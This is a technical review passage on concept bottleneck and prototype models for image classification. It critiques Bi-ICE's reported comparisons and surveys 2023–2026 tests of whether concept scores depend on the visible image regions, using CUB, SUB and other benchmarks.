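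With many classes, a fully shared model of this kind can have more parameters than one with prototypes that each belong to one class. If each of Label-free CBM's 4,505 ImageNet concepts passed 16 numbers to a layer for 1,000 classes, that layer would need about 72 million weights. Bi-ICE avoids this growth by adding its concept vectors together before the class layer, but each concept's contribution can't be read from the sum.

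### Accuracy on matched and unmatched backbones

Hong and colleagues also trained each backbone without Bi-ICE under the same conditions. This table gives accuracy in percent. ViT refers to ViT-T for CIFAR-100, ViT-S for ImageNet and ViT-L for CUB.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with Bi-ICE | ViT | ViT with Bi-ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
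| CUB | 79.4 | 79.7 | 87.7 | 90.3 |

Adding Bi-ICE changes accuracy by less than half a point in five of the six cases. In the sixth, ViT-L on CUB, accuracy rises by 2.6 points. With ViT-S on CUB, it rises from 81.3% to 85.3%. Both CUB models have additional parameters, about as many as two transformer blocks contain. Adding two ordinary blocks to the plain backbone would show whether the concepts contribute to the gain.

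The comparisons with other concept-based models are less reliable. The 2024 version of the paper compared Bi-ICE's 90.3% accuracy using ViT-L with the best published results of prototype networks, which ranged from 84.3% to 87.6%, but most of those networks used backbones less than a tenth as large. The revised version uses ViT-S instead, and Bi-ICE's accuracy is 85.3%, below ProtoPool's 87.6% and Deformable ProtoPNet's 86.5%.

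ProtoPool's figure combines the predictions of five networks, and the 84.8% for ProtoPNet combines three. A single ProtoPool network reached 85.5%, about the same as Bi-ICE. ProtoPool also benefited from pretraining on iNaturalist, which includes many birds. The revised comparison therefore puts Bi-ICE at a disadvantage in some respects, and it cannot establish which way of using concepts is better.

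Hong and colleagues also state that prototype networks cannot share prototypes across classes, but their table includes ProtoPool and PIP-Net, which do. The comparison is therefore not between methods that share across classes and methods that don't.

For CBMs, they copied the results for competing methods from another paper, whose models used CLIP encoders. Those models were also trained differently. LaBo, for example, learns a linear layer on fixed CLIP features, while Bi-ICE trains its backbone along with the concepts. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports quite different figures for the same methods with CLIP's ViT-L/14. The table shows both sets of results in percent.

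| Model | CUB: Hong and colleagues | CUB: Zhong and colleagues | CIFAR-100: Hong and colleagues | CIFAR-100: Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 63.9 | 56.2 | 57.2 | 80.2 |
| Label-free CBM | 74.5 | 79.0 | 65.3 | 81.1 |
| LaBo | 71.8 | 82.0 | 69.1 | 86.1 |

Bi-ICE reached 85.1% on CIFAR-100, 16 points above LaBo in the first comparison and one point below it in the second. In the second comparison, LaBo used a much larger encoder than the ViT-T that Bi-ICE used for this dataset. On CUB, Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary CBM with DINOv2's ViT-B, which is less than a third the size of ViT-L, and it reached 90.1%. Bi-ICE's lead over earlier CBMs on birds could therefore come from the backbone and its training.

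The choice of images also complicates the comparisons. For CUB, Hong and colleagues list all 5,994 usual training images, 1,000 validation images and 4,794 test images. The usual test set has 5,794 images, so the validation images must come from it, although they write that they took them from the training data. For ImageNet, they list 255,224 training images and 20,000 test images, far fewer than the usual 1.28 million and 50,000. Their three CIFAR-100 sets add up to 70,000 images, but CIFAR-100 has only 60,000, so either the sets overlap or one of the numbers is wrong. These choices matter less for the comparison with the plain backbones, which presumably used the same images.

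Zhu and colleagues retrained several prototype networks on the same encoders, and their experiments show the effect of the backbone most clearly. This table shows their results on CUB in percent, with five prototypes per class. Consistency is again the share of prototypes that keep to one body part.

| Model | Prototypes | Accuracy, DINO | Accuracy, DINOv2 | Consistency, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
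| ProtoPNet | Class-owned | 78.9 | 88.2 | 1.3 |
| ProtoPool | Partly shared | 78.2 | 89.9 | 29.3 |
| TesNet | Class-owned | 82.3 | 90.4 | 58.6 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | Class-owned | 84.5 | 90.1 | 67.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | Class-owned | 86.9 | 90.8 | 66.4 |

Replacing DINO with DINOv2 raised ProtoPool's accuracy by 11.7 points, whereas the accuracies of all five models on DINOv2 are within 2.7 points of one another. When the backbones differ, a gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one sharing strategy is better than another. Accuracy is also a poor measure of prototype quality. With DINOv2, ProtoPNet classifies 88.2% of the photographs correctly, but almost none of its prototypes are consistent, and in Zhu and colleagues' examples the prototypes mostly respond to areas outside the bird. This is consistent with the problem Xue and colleagues described.

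Another test comes closer to isolating the effect of updating the concept vectors for each image. Hong and colleagues trained Bi-ICE and the Concept Transformer on ViT-T to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories, using the 100 original classes as concepts. Concept accuracy was 83.4% for Bi-ICE and 73.3% for the Concept Transformer, and category accuracy was 93.0% and 92.1%, respectively. Bi-ICE, which updates its vectors, predicted concepts much better, but each concept belongs to only one category, so the task involves no sharing.

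### Fifty concepts or two hundred

Hong and colleagues varied the number of shared concept vectors for ImageNet. The plain ViT-S reached 76.5%.

| Concept vectors | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 76.28 | 76.31 | 76.43 | 76.35 |

The differences are no larger than the reported variation of 0.1 to 0.2 points. One explanation is that 50 well-chosen concepts are enough to distinguish 1,000 classes, which is possible in principle because even ten yes-or-no concepts can give each class a different code. Still, it would be remarkable if 50 nameable properties separated 1,000 kinds of object almost as well as an unrestricted network. Label-free CBM used 4,505 phrases for ImageNet and still lost about four points.

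A more likely explanation is that the updated vectors carry much of the information about the class. With ViT-S, each vector has 384 numbers, so even a few vectors can describe an image in detail. Accuracy would then depend little on the number of vectors. A model with fewer than 50 vectors would show whether accuracy ever falls, but the experiment does not include one.

Smaller experiments support this explanation. Hong and colleagues trained a model with five concept vectors on 20 fish-like ImageNet classes and judged three of the vectors sufficient. One focused on the head, one on the body, and one on the fins and tail. Tench and goldfish have all of these parts, so the presence of the parts cannot distinguish the two species. The model needs information about how the head or fins look, which the updated vectors can contain.

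In a user study, participants saw the images that best matched each of 20 concepts that Bi-ICE had learned from bird images without concept labels. They chose a body part, a colour and an action for each concept. Cramér's V measures how strongly their answers were related to the concept, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (fully determined by it). It was 0.82 for body parts and 0.41 for colours. The shared concepts therefore correspond more clearly to body parts than to properties such as "yellow belly".

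Concept labels also make very little difference to Bi-ICE's accuracy. Using a ViT-L backbone, it reached 90.3% on CUB with the labels and 90.1% without them. Rigotti and colleagues' model, whose class layer receives only concept scores, lost 11 points without labels. The two experiments differ in other ways, but this contrast would be expected if information about the class can bypass the concept scores in Bi-ICE.

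Hong and colleagues tested whether the concepts affect predictions by removing them one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed concepts in random order. This shows that high-scoring concepts matter, but not whether the effect comes from the score or the vector, because removing a concept removes both.

The model by Zhong and colleagues also gathers information from the patches separately for each concept, but it passes only the similarity between the result and the concept's text vector to the class layer. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, it reached 89.1% on CUB, compared with 85.5% for a linear probe. Accuracy fell when concepts shared attention queries, to 86.3% with one query for every ten concepts and 73.5% with one for every hundred.

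A similar change to Bi-ICE would give the class layer only the average scores from step 5. If the model still reached about 76% on ImageNet with 50 concepts, the flat curve would be good evidence that a small shared set is enough.

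## Whether concept scores follow what is visible, 2023 to 2026

A concept score is grounded if it depends on the visible evidence a person would use to judge the concept. The score for "yellow belly" should fall when a leaf covers the belly and stay the same when a leaf covers the crown. Grounding also determines whether classes actually share a concept. If the score rises in one photograph because the model recognises a kingbird and in another because it recognises a warbler, the single "yellow belly" vector is in effect several species detectors. Concept accuracy on CUB cannot show whether a score is grounded, because a model can recognise the species and predict the concepts listed for it. From 2023, researchers built tests in which the named part and the rest of the picture can point to different answers.

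### Evidence from the wrong place

Training labels for a CBM usually record whether a concept is present, but not where. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, asked whether a CBM's scores depend on the concepts or on other features of the image. They found that strong correlation between concepts raises the risk that a model cannot tell them apart. Farhadi and colleagues had found the same problem in 2009, when "wheel" classifiers learned to detect metal.

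Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, calculated how accurate a model can be from correlations alone. Suppose it already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s facts about them each indicate whether the belly is yellow, with an error of at most α. If each fact holds in at least a share β of the images, some predictor that uses only these facts has an error of at most

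α + (1 − β)^s

If the facts are independent, the second term is the chance that none of them holds. With ten facts that each hold in 30% of images, and α = 0.02, the limit is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.048. A model could then be right about the belly in more than 95% of photographs without using any of the pixels that show it.

Raman and colleagues first tested networks on simple pictures with a square or a triangle at each of up to eight positions. The shapes were uncorrelated, so the networks could not infer one from another. The networks reached 100% concept accuracy. The researchers then searched for the change outside a concept's position that most altered its score. On average, the score changed by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 for networks with seven layers. These image changes, like those Hoffmann and colleagues used to move prototypes, do not arise in ordinary pictures,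 so they show that a score can depend on distant pixels but not that it usually does.

A milder test is to black out part of the picture. The table gives the average change in concept scores when the blacked-out area is the part the concept refers to and when it is an unrelated part. COCO is a collection of photos of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Dataset | Model | Own part masked | Unrelated part masked |
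|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

On the shapes, the ordinary CBM passes this test easily. On CUB, the choice of which part to mask hardly affects any model's concept scores. In one example, the predicted tail colour stays the same after the tail is masked. Raman and colleagues are hopeful about concept embedding models, which were less sensitive to the worst-case changes on the shapes. The masking results give little reason for this hope, since a score can be stable because it barely depends on what is visible.

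They also varied how many different combinations of concepts the training images contained. With more combinations, a concept's score differed less between images with the same value for that concept. This result is hard to interpret on CUB with class-level labels, because removing combinations also removes species and training images.

### Playing cards with correct labels

CUB's class-level labels are wrong when a bird's part is hidden, and they never vary within a species. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, separated these two faults using pictures of three playing cards. The concepts are the cards, and the classes are poker hands such as a pair or a flush. Every card labelled as present is visible, so no label is wrong.

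In one version, the three cards are random. In another, each of six hands always consists of the same three cards, just as a species in CUB always has the same concepts. The two and four of hearts then appear only in the straight flush, always together, so nothing in the training images distinguishes them.

Furby and colleagues used heatmaps to measure how much of the positive evidence for a card lay on that card and how much on the other two. With random cards, the share on the card itself was mostly between 70% and 80%. With fixed hands, it was low for most cards, with the clear exceptions of the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each occur in two different hands. Lack of variation is therefore enough to prevent good grounding, even when every label is correct. Concept accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was 99.99% for the fixed hands and 99.93% for the random cards.

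The same researchers tested 13 findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart. The heatmaps for different findings highlighted different regions when labels varied from image to image, but nearly the same region when every image of a class had the same findings. Even with varying labels, the best finding had slightly less than 40% of its positive evidence inside the outlines radiologists drew.

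### Birds with one attribute replaced

The most direct test for CUB uses pictures of birds that differ from their species' list in one respect. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 generated pictures of this kind, for example of a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator that received only this description drew an ordinary blue jay, so Bader and colleagues generated two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the generator's output for the two pictures wherever it was similar, which carried the yellow crown over to the jay. They reduced this averaging toward the end and discarded the second picture.

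The researchers chose 33 species that the generator draws reliably and 45 attributes that a vision-language model recognises well, giving 1,485 combinations. For each combination, they generated 500 pictures and kept the 50 with the model's highest confidence for the new attribute. They dropped combinations with too few good pictures, and volunteers checked a sample for each attribute. This left 768 combinations covering 32 attributes. Only 17 of these attributes are among the 112 concepts usually used to train CBMs, so the results for CBMs cover about half of the attributes.

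The table shows, in percent, how often each model reported the new attribute, how often it still reported the replaced one, and its accuracy on ordinary CUB concepts.

| Model | Training labels | New attribute reported | Replaced attribute reported | CUB concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | Class-level | 40.8 | 48.4 | 96.7 |
| Joint CBM | Class-level | 34.3 | 46.0 | 96.9 |
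| Separate network for each concept | Class-level | 0.4 | 0.0 | 79.4 |
| Concept embedding model | Class-level | 45.7 | 12.8 | 81.3 |
| Independent CBM | Image-level | 32.8 | 26.4 | 85.3 |
| Joint CBM | Image-level | 27.1 | 32.9 | 86.0 |
| People | – | 94.0 | 3.2 | 82.5 |

People found the new attribute in 94.0% of cases and the best model in 45.7%. Another model, with 96.9% accuracy on CUB, found it in only 34.3%. In the last column, the figure for people is the share of workers' labels that match the species-wide list. Both CBMs with class-level labels match that list far better than the people who described individual photographs did.

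Bader and colleagues stress that every model scored below chance, which they set at 50%. That baseline suits a coin toss but is too high for rare attributes. A model that reported each concept at random, as often as it occurs in CUB's labels, would find the new attribute only 10% to 20% of the time. It is fairer to compare the two middle columns, because a model that ignored the picture would report the new attribute and the replaced one about equally often. By this standard, the concept embedding model responded to the change. The two CBMs with class-level labels did worse than a model that ignored the picture would, since they reported the missing attribute more often than the visible one. The two columns may not cover exactly the same attributes, so small differences mean little.

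*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November 2026 with six models, including hard CBMs and Almudévar and colleagues' minimal CBM. The models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases and still predicted the replaced one in 39% to 50%. The concept embedding model lost its earlier advantage, with rates of 32.6% and 47.7%. This version matched CUB's species-wide concept labels more closely than the one in the original test, with 96% accuracy against 81.3%, but responded less to the picture.

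Some of the errors could arise because generated pictures differ from photographs. Bader and colleagues do not report concept accuracy on generated birds with no replaced attribute, which would show how large this effect is. For 6 of the 33 species, volunteers also recognised the original bird in no more than half of the pictures. But poor image quality alone would not explain why a CBM predicts a blue crown on a jay whose crown is yellow, and people had little trouble with the same pictures.

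Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar encoders, which many recent CBMs use to score concepts. Each encoder had to choose either one attribute from a group, such as crown colours, or "none". Chance in this task is 9.3%, so the best result, 46.8% for EVA-CLIP, is five times chance and is not comparable with the 45.7% above. People reached 92.4%. EVA-CLIP chose the replaced attribute in 22.4% of cases, more than twice the chance rate. None of these encoders depends on CUB's class-level labels, so those labels cannot be the only reason models infer an attribute from the species.

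### How much the concept labels can explain

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species in each photograph from the workers' labels alone. Using the usual 112 concepts, the best of three kinds of classifier reached 37.5% accuracy, while CBMs commonly exceed 70%.

A classifier could exceed this figure, because the workers' labels are noisy and an image can show degrees of yellow that "present" and "absent" do not capture. The figure also depends on the list of concepts, since Yan and colleagues had reached 47.4% with the workers' labels for all 312 attributes. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as the centre of a range but do not give its width.

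They also found that the workers' labels agree with the species-wide ones for 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Bader and colleagues had reported only 57.5%, but that figure covers 17 attributes and appears to count only photographs of species whose list includes the attribute. Bader and colleagues' figure for all 112 concepts is 82.5%, which is higher because most labels are "absent" in both versions.

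A rough calculation shows that the two figures are compatible. According to Saralajew and colleagues, in about 36% of the disagreements the list includes a concept that the worker did not see. These cases make up 0.36 × 18%, or 6.5%, of all pairs. If 10% to 20% of the list entries are "present", workers contradict 65% to 32% of those entries and agree with 35% to 68%, a range that includes the 57.5%.

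In the other 64% of disagreements, the worker saw something that is missing from the list, such as the plumage of the rarer sex. Keeping only the labels workers were certain of raised agreement to just 84%, so careless answers are not the main cause. A model whose predictions exactly matched what the workers saw would have a concept accuracy of about 82%. CBMs reach 95% or more, which is possible only if they predict what is typical of the species.

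### Species information in the concept scores

Information beyond what the concepts explain can reach the class layer either by bypassing the concept scores or through the scores themselves. To separate the two, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores alone, first unrounded and then rounded to yes or no. The table gives species accuracy in percent.

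| Model | Training labels | Model's own prediction | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | Class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Concept embedding model | Image-level | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| Joint CBM | Class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Joint CBM | Image-level | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |

The bypass gap is the difference between the model's own accuracy and the probe's. For the concept embedding model, the gap is 7.2 points with class-level labels and 15.3 with image-level labels. A probe on the model's concept vectors closed nearly all of this gap, so the vectors contain the missing information. The CBM's gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels is harder to interpret because its class layer receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may come from differences in training between that layer and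 the probe.

Most of the excess accuracy comes through the scores. Even when rounded, the scores of the CBM with image-level labels identify 52.1% of the birds, well above the 37.5% that the workers' own yes-or-no labels allow. Some of this difference may be legitimate, because a trained model can smooth out individual workers' mistakes. With class-level labels, rounding has almost no effect, since the list alone identifies the species.

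Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the image could influence a score. They used BagNet, a convolutional network in which each cell depends only on one small square of the image. A 33 × 33 pixel square covers about 2% of the image. In this experiment, the model learned only the concepts, and a probe then measured how well the scores identified the species. All versions used cosine similarity and class-level labels. A "head" is the layer that converts a cell's features into the vector that the model compares with a concept vector.

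| Backbone | Area behind each cell | Heads | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most of the image | One per concept | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Most of the image | One for all concepts | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| BagNet | 33 × 33 pixels | One per concept | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet | 33 × 33 pixels | One for all concepts | 77.2 | 20.6 |
| BagNet | 17 × 17 pixels | One per concept | 84.0 | 32.0 |
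| BagNet | 9 × 9 pixels | One per concept | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Going from ResNet-50 to 33-pixel squares lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores therefore comes from outside a small patch. The further drops are less informative, because a 9-pixel square is too small to show the shape of a beak, and concept accuracy at that size is no better than always answering "absent". Saralajew and colleagues warn that changing the backbone changes more than the visible area, and they say they did not test every combination of settings. They also note that 42.8% is close to what the true labels support. With image-level labels, however, the same design reaches only 25.2%, so the match is only approximate.

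Adding the class loss to the 33-pixel version raised species accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Joint training therefore made the scores less reliable indicators of the concepts as it improved species prediction, even though each score depended on a single patch.

#### One head or many

With ResNet-50, concept accuracy was 95.8% with separate heads and 82.5% with a common head. This difference concerns sharing between concepts and is not evidence against sharing across classes, because all 200 species use the same 112 concept vectors in both versions.

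The result also depends on the use of cosine similarity. Suppose the vector for "yellow wing" is (1, 0) and the vector for "striped wing" is (0, 1). With a common head, a cell that shows a yellow, striped wing has one feature vector for both concepts. That vector matches both equally well when it points halfway between them, where its cosine with each is 0.71. With ten perpendicular concept vectors, the highest cosine it can have with all of them at once is 0.32. The dot product has no such limit because it grows with the length of the feature vector, so a vector of (5, 5) would score 5 on both concepts. Separate heads give each concept its own feature vector, so both cosines can reach 1.

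The joint CBM in the same study supports this explanation. It computes all its scores from common features by dot product and has a concept accuracy of 94.8%, although its backbone and photo cropping also differ. A separate test on a standard CBM showed a drawback of the dot product: the lengths of the vectors accounted for 99.7% of the variation in concept scores, and images with long feature vectors scored highly on many concepts at once.

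### The head in place of the wing

Each BagNet score comes from one patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could locate that patch exactly and check whether it was near the right part of the bird. They counted a patch as correct if its centre was within about 34 pixels of the part's recorded position, in an image 224 pixels wide. They tested only visible parts and correctly predicted concepts. The table shows the percentage of correct patches.

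| Part that the concept describes | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With class-level labels, the strongest evidence for wing, body and tail concepts usually came from the head. The head distinguishes species well, so it also predicts the other concepts assigned to each species. Image-level labels weakened this shortcut, but the evidence for tail and leg concepts still came almost entirely from other parts of the image. A stricter test compared concepts with the same description on different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly. The patch with the strongest evidence for a concept was closer to the correct part than to the other part in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with image-level labels, compared with 50% expected by chance.

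The occlusion test blurs a part and measures how far the scores of its concepts fall. It also works for models whose scores do not come from single patches. For the concept embedding model, blurring the part a concept describes lowered the score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and a user inspecting the concept scores would find almost no reason for the change.

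For the BagNet version, the score fell by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than for a random area. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. Saralajew and colleagues advise against comparing the two models directly, because their scales, backbones and cropping differ.

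### Beyond CUB

Much of the evidence on grounding comes from one dataset, CUB, which much of the field also uses. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 123 papers on CBMs since 2020, of which 72 used CUB. Alshami and colleagues also ran their six models on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, in which people have outlined the parts of animals and objects. They used heatmaps to measure how much of the positive evidence for a concept lay inside the correct outline. With Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, the share was 26% to 40% on CUB, 11% to 17% on PartImageNet and 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part. Another method gave 53% to 68% on CUB, so the absolute values mean little, but all three methods they tried gave lower values on the other two datasets than on CUB. Smaller parts in those datasets explain some of this difference.

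PartImageNet has only 40 part concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts reaches about 12% accuracy. Hard CBMs, which pass on only yes-or-no values, reached 9% to 10%. Models that pass on graded scores or vectors reached 71% to 75%, although their concept accuracy was about the same. Most of their class accuracy must therefore come from something other than which parts are present. Hard CBMs had virtually no measurable leakage of extra information through their scores, but they were no better than the other models at basing those scores on the right part of the picture.

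Artificial data lets researchers change one condition at a time. Skirzyński and colleagues drew robots of two fictional types, which differ in features such as the shape of the head and feet. An ordinary network told the types apart in 88% of cases. The table shows how a CBM's accuracy, in percent, changed when a user with perfect knowledge corrected every uncertain concept.

| Source of concepts | Before correction | After correction |
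|---|---|---|
| The concepts that define the types | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| Concepts that people would list from the training images | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| The same list, with labels from CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 |
| List written by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 68.4 |

Correcting concept scores helped when the concept labels were accurate and did harm when software had produced the concept list or the labels. The researchers then rounded each of the model's own scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although no concept had changed, because the class layer had relied on the exact size of the scores. Any correction removed that information. Saralajew and colleagues argue that ungrounded scores undermine interventions but do not test any, so this experiment supplies part of the missing evidence.

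The second row shows a different limit, which is that corrections cannot supply a concept missing from the list. The training images contained only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the others. Even with every listed concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

A second benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a Sudoku board is valid, with one concept for each of the board's 27 rows, columns and blocks. Together, these concepts fully determine the answer. When 99% accuracy was required, a CBM could decide 80% of clearly legible boards without help, and an ordinary network only 3%. At a lower resolution, each concept was only slightly harder to detect, but the CBM's share fell to 59%. Errors add up quickly over 27 concepts. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of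 boards contain at least one error, and this rises to 50% if each is wrong 2.5% of the time.

Correlation between concepts can also help interventions. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* reports that, in a test with coloured digits, corrections became more effective as concepts became more correlated. When colour and number go together, correcting the colour also helps to identify the number. This benefit lasts only while new images follow the same pattern, a condition that SUB removes.

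### Remedies

The best-supported changes are to the training data. Raman and colleagues recommend varied combinations of concepts. Furby and colleagues also recommend variety, along with labels that describe the individual image. On CUB, image-level labels moved the evidence for body and wing concepts closer to the right parts. In Bader and colleagues' test, they made CBMs much less likely to report the replaced attribute, but also somewhat less likely to report the new one. Image-level labels therefore help, but CUB's are noisy, and its real birds do not provide the combinations of concepts that would let a model learn a jay's crown separately from the rest of the bird.

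Changing only the training has helped less. Raman and colleagues tried stopping early, penalising large weights and training on altered images, but none of these made concept scores independent of distant pixels without reducing accuracy. Heidemann and colleagues report promising first results from weighting the loss. Training a separate network for each concept should prevent concepts from sharing features, but the model trained this way found 0.4% of the new attributes in SUB and seems to have predicted "absent" almost every time.

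Some remedies have passed tests that do not measure whether concept scores follow what is visible. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) introduces a model called Coop-CBM and tests it on CUB with an artificial correlation, in which groups of 20 species share a level of random noise in their concept labels. Coop-CBM's species accuracy was 71.9%, slightly above the 71.0% of a joint CBM. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the concept layer so that meaningless concepts no longer give high accuracy, but a well-chosen concept can still get its score from the wrong part.

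*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) separates the vectors of correlated concepts after training by making them closer to perpendicular while keeping each one accurate. In tests on photographs of faces and on artificial birds, removing one concept from a network's features then disturbed correlated concepts less. SUB could be used to test directly whether such vectors would also find a yellow crown on a blue jay.
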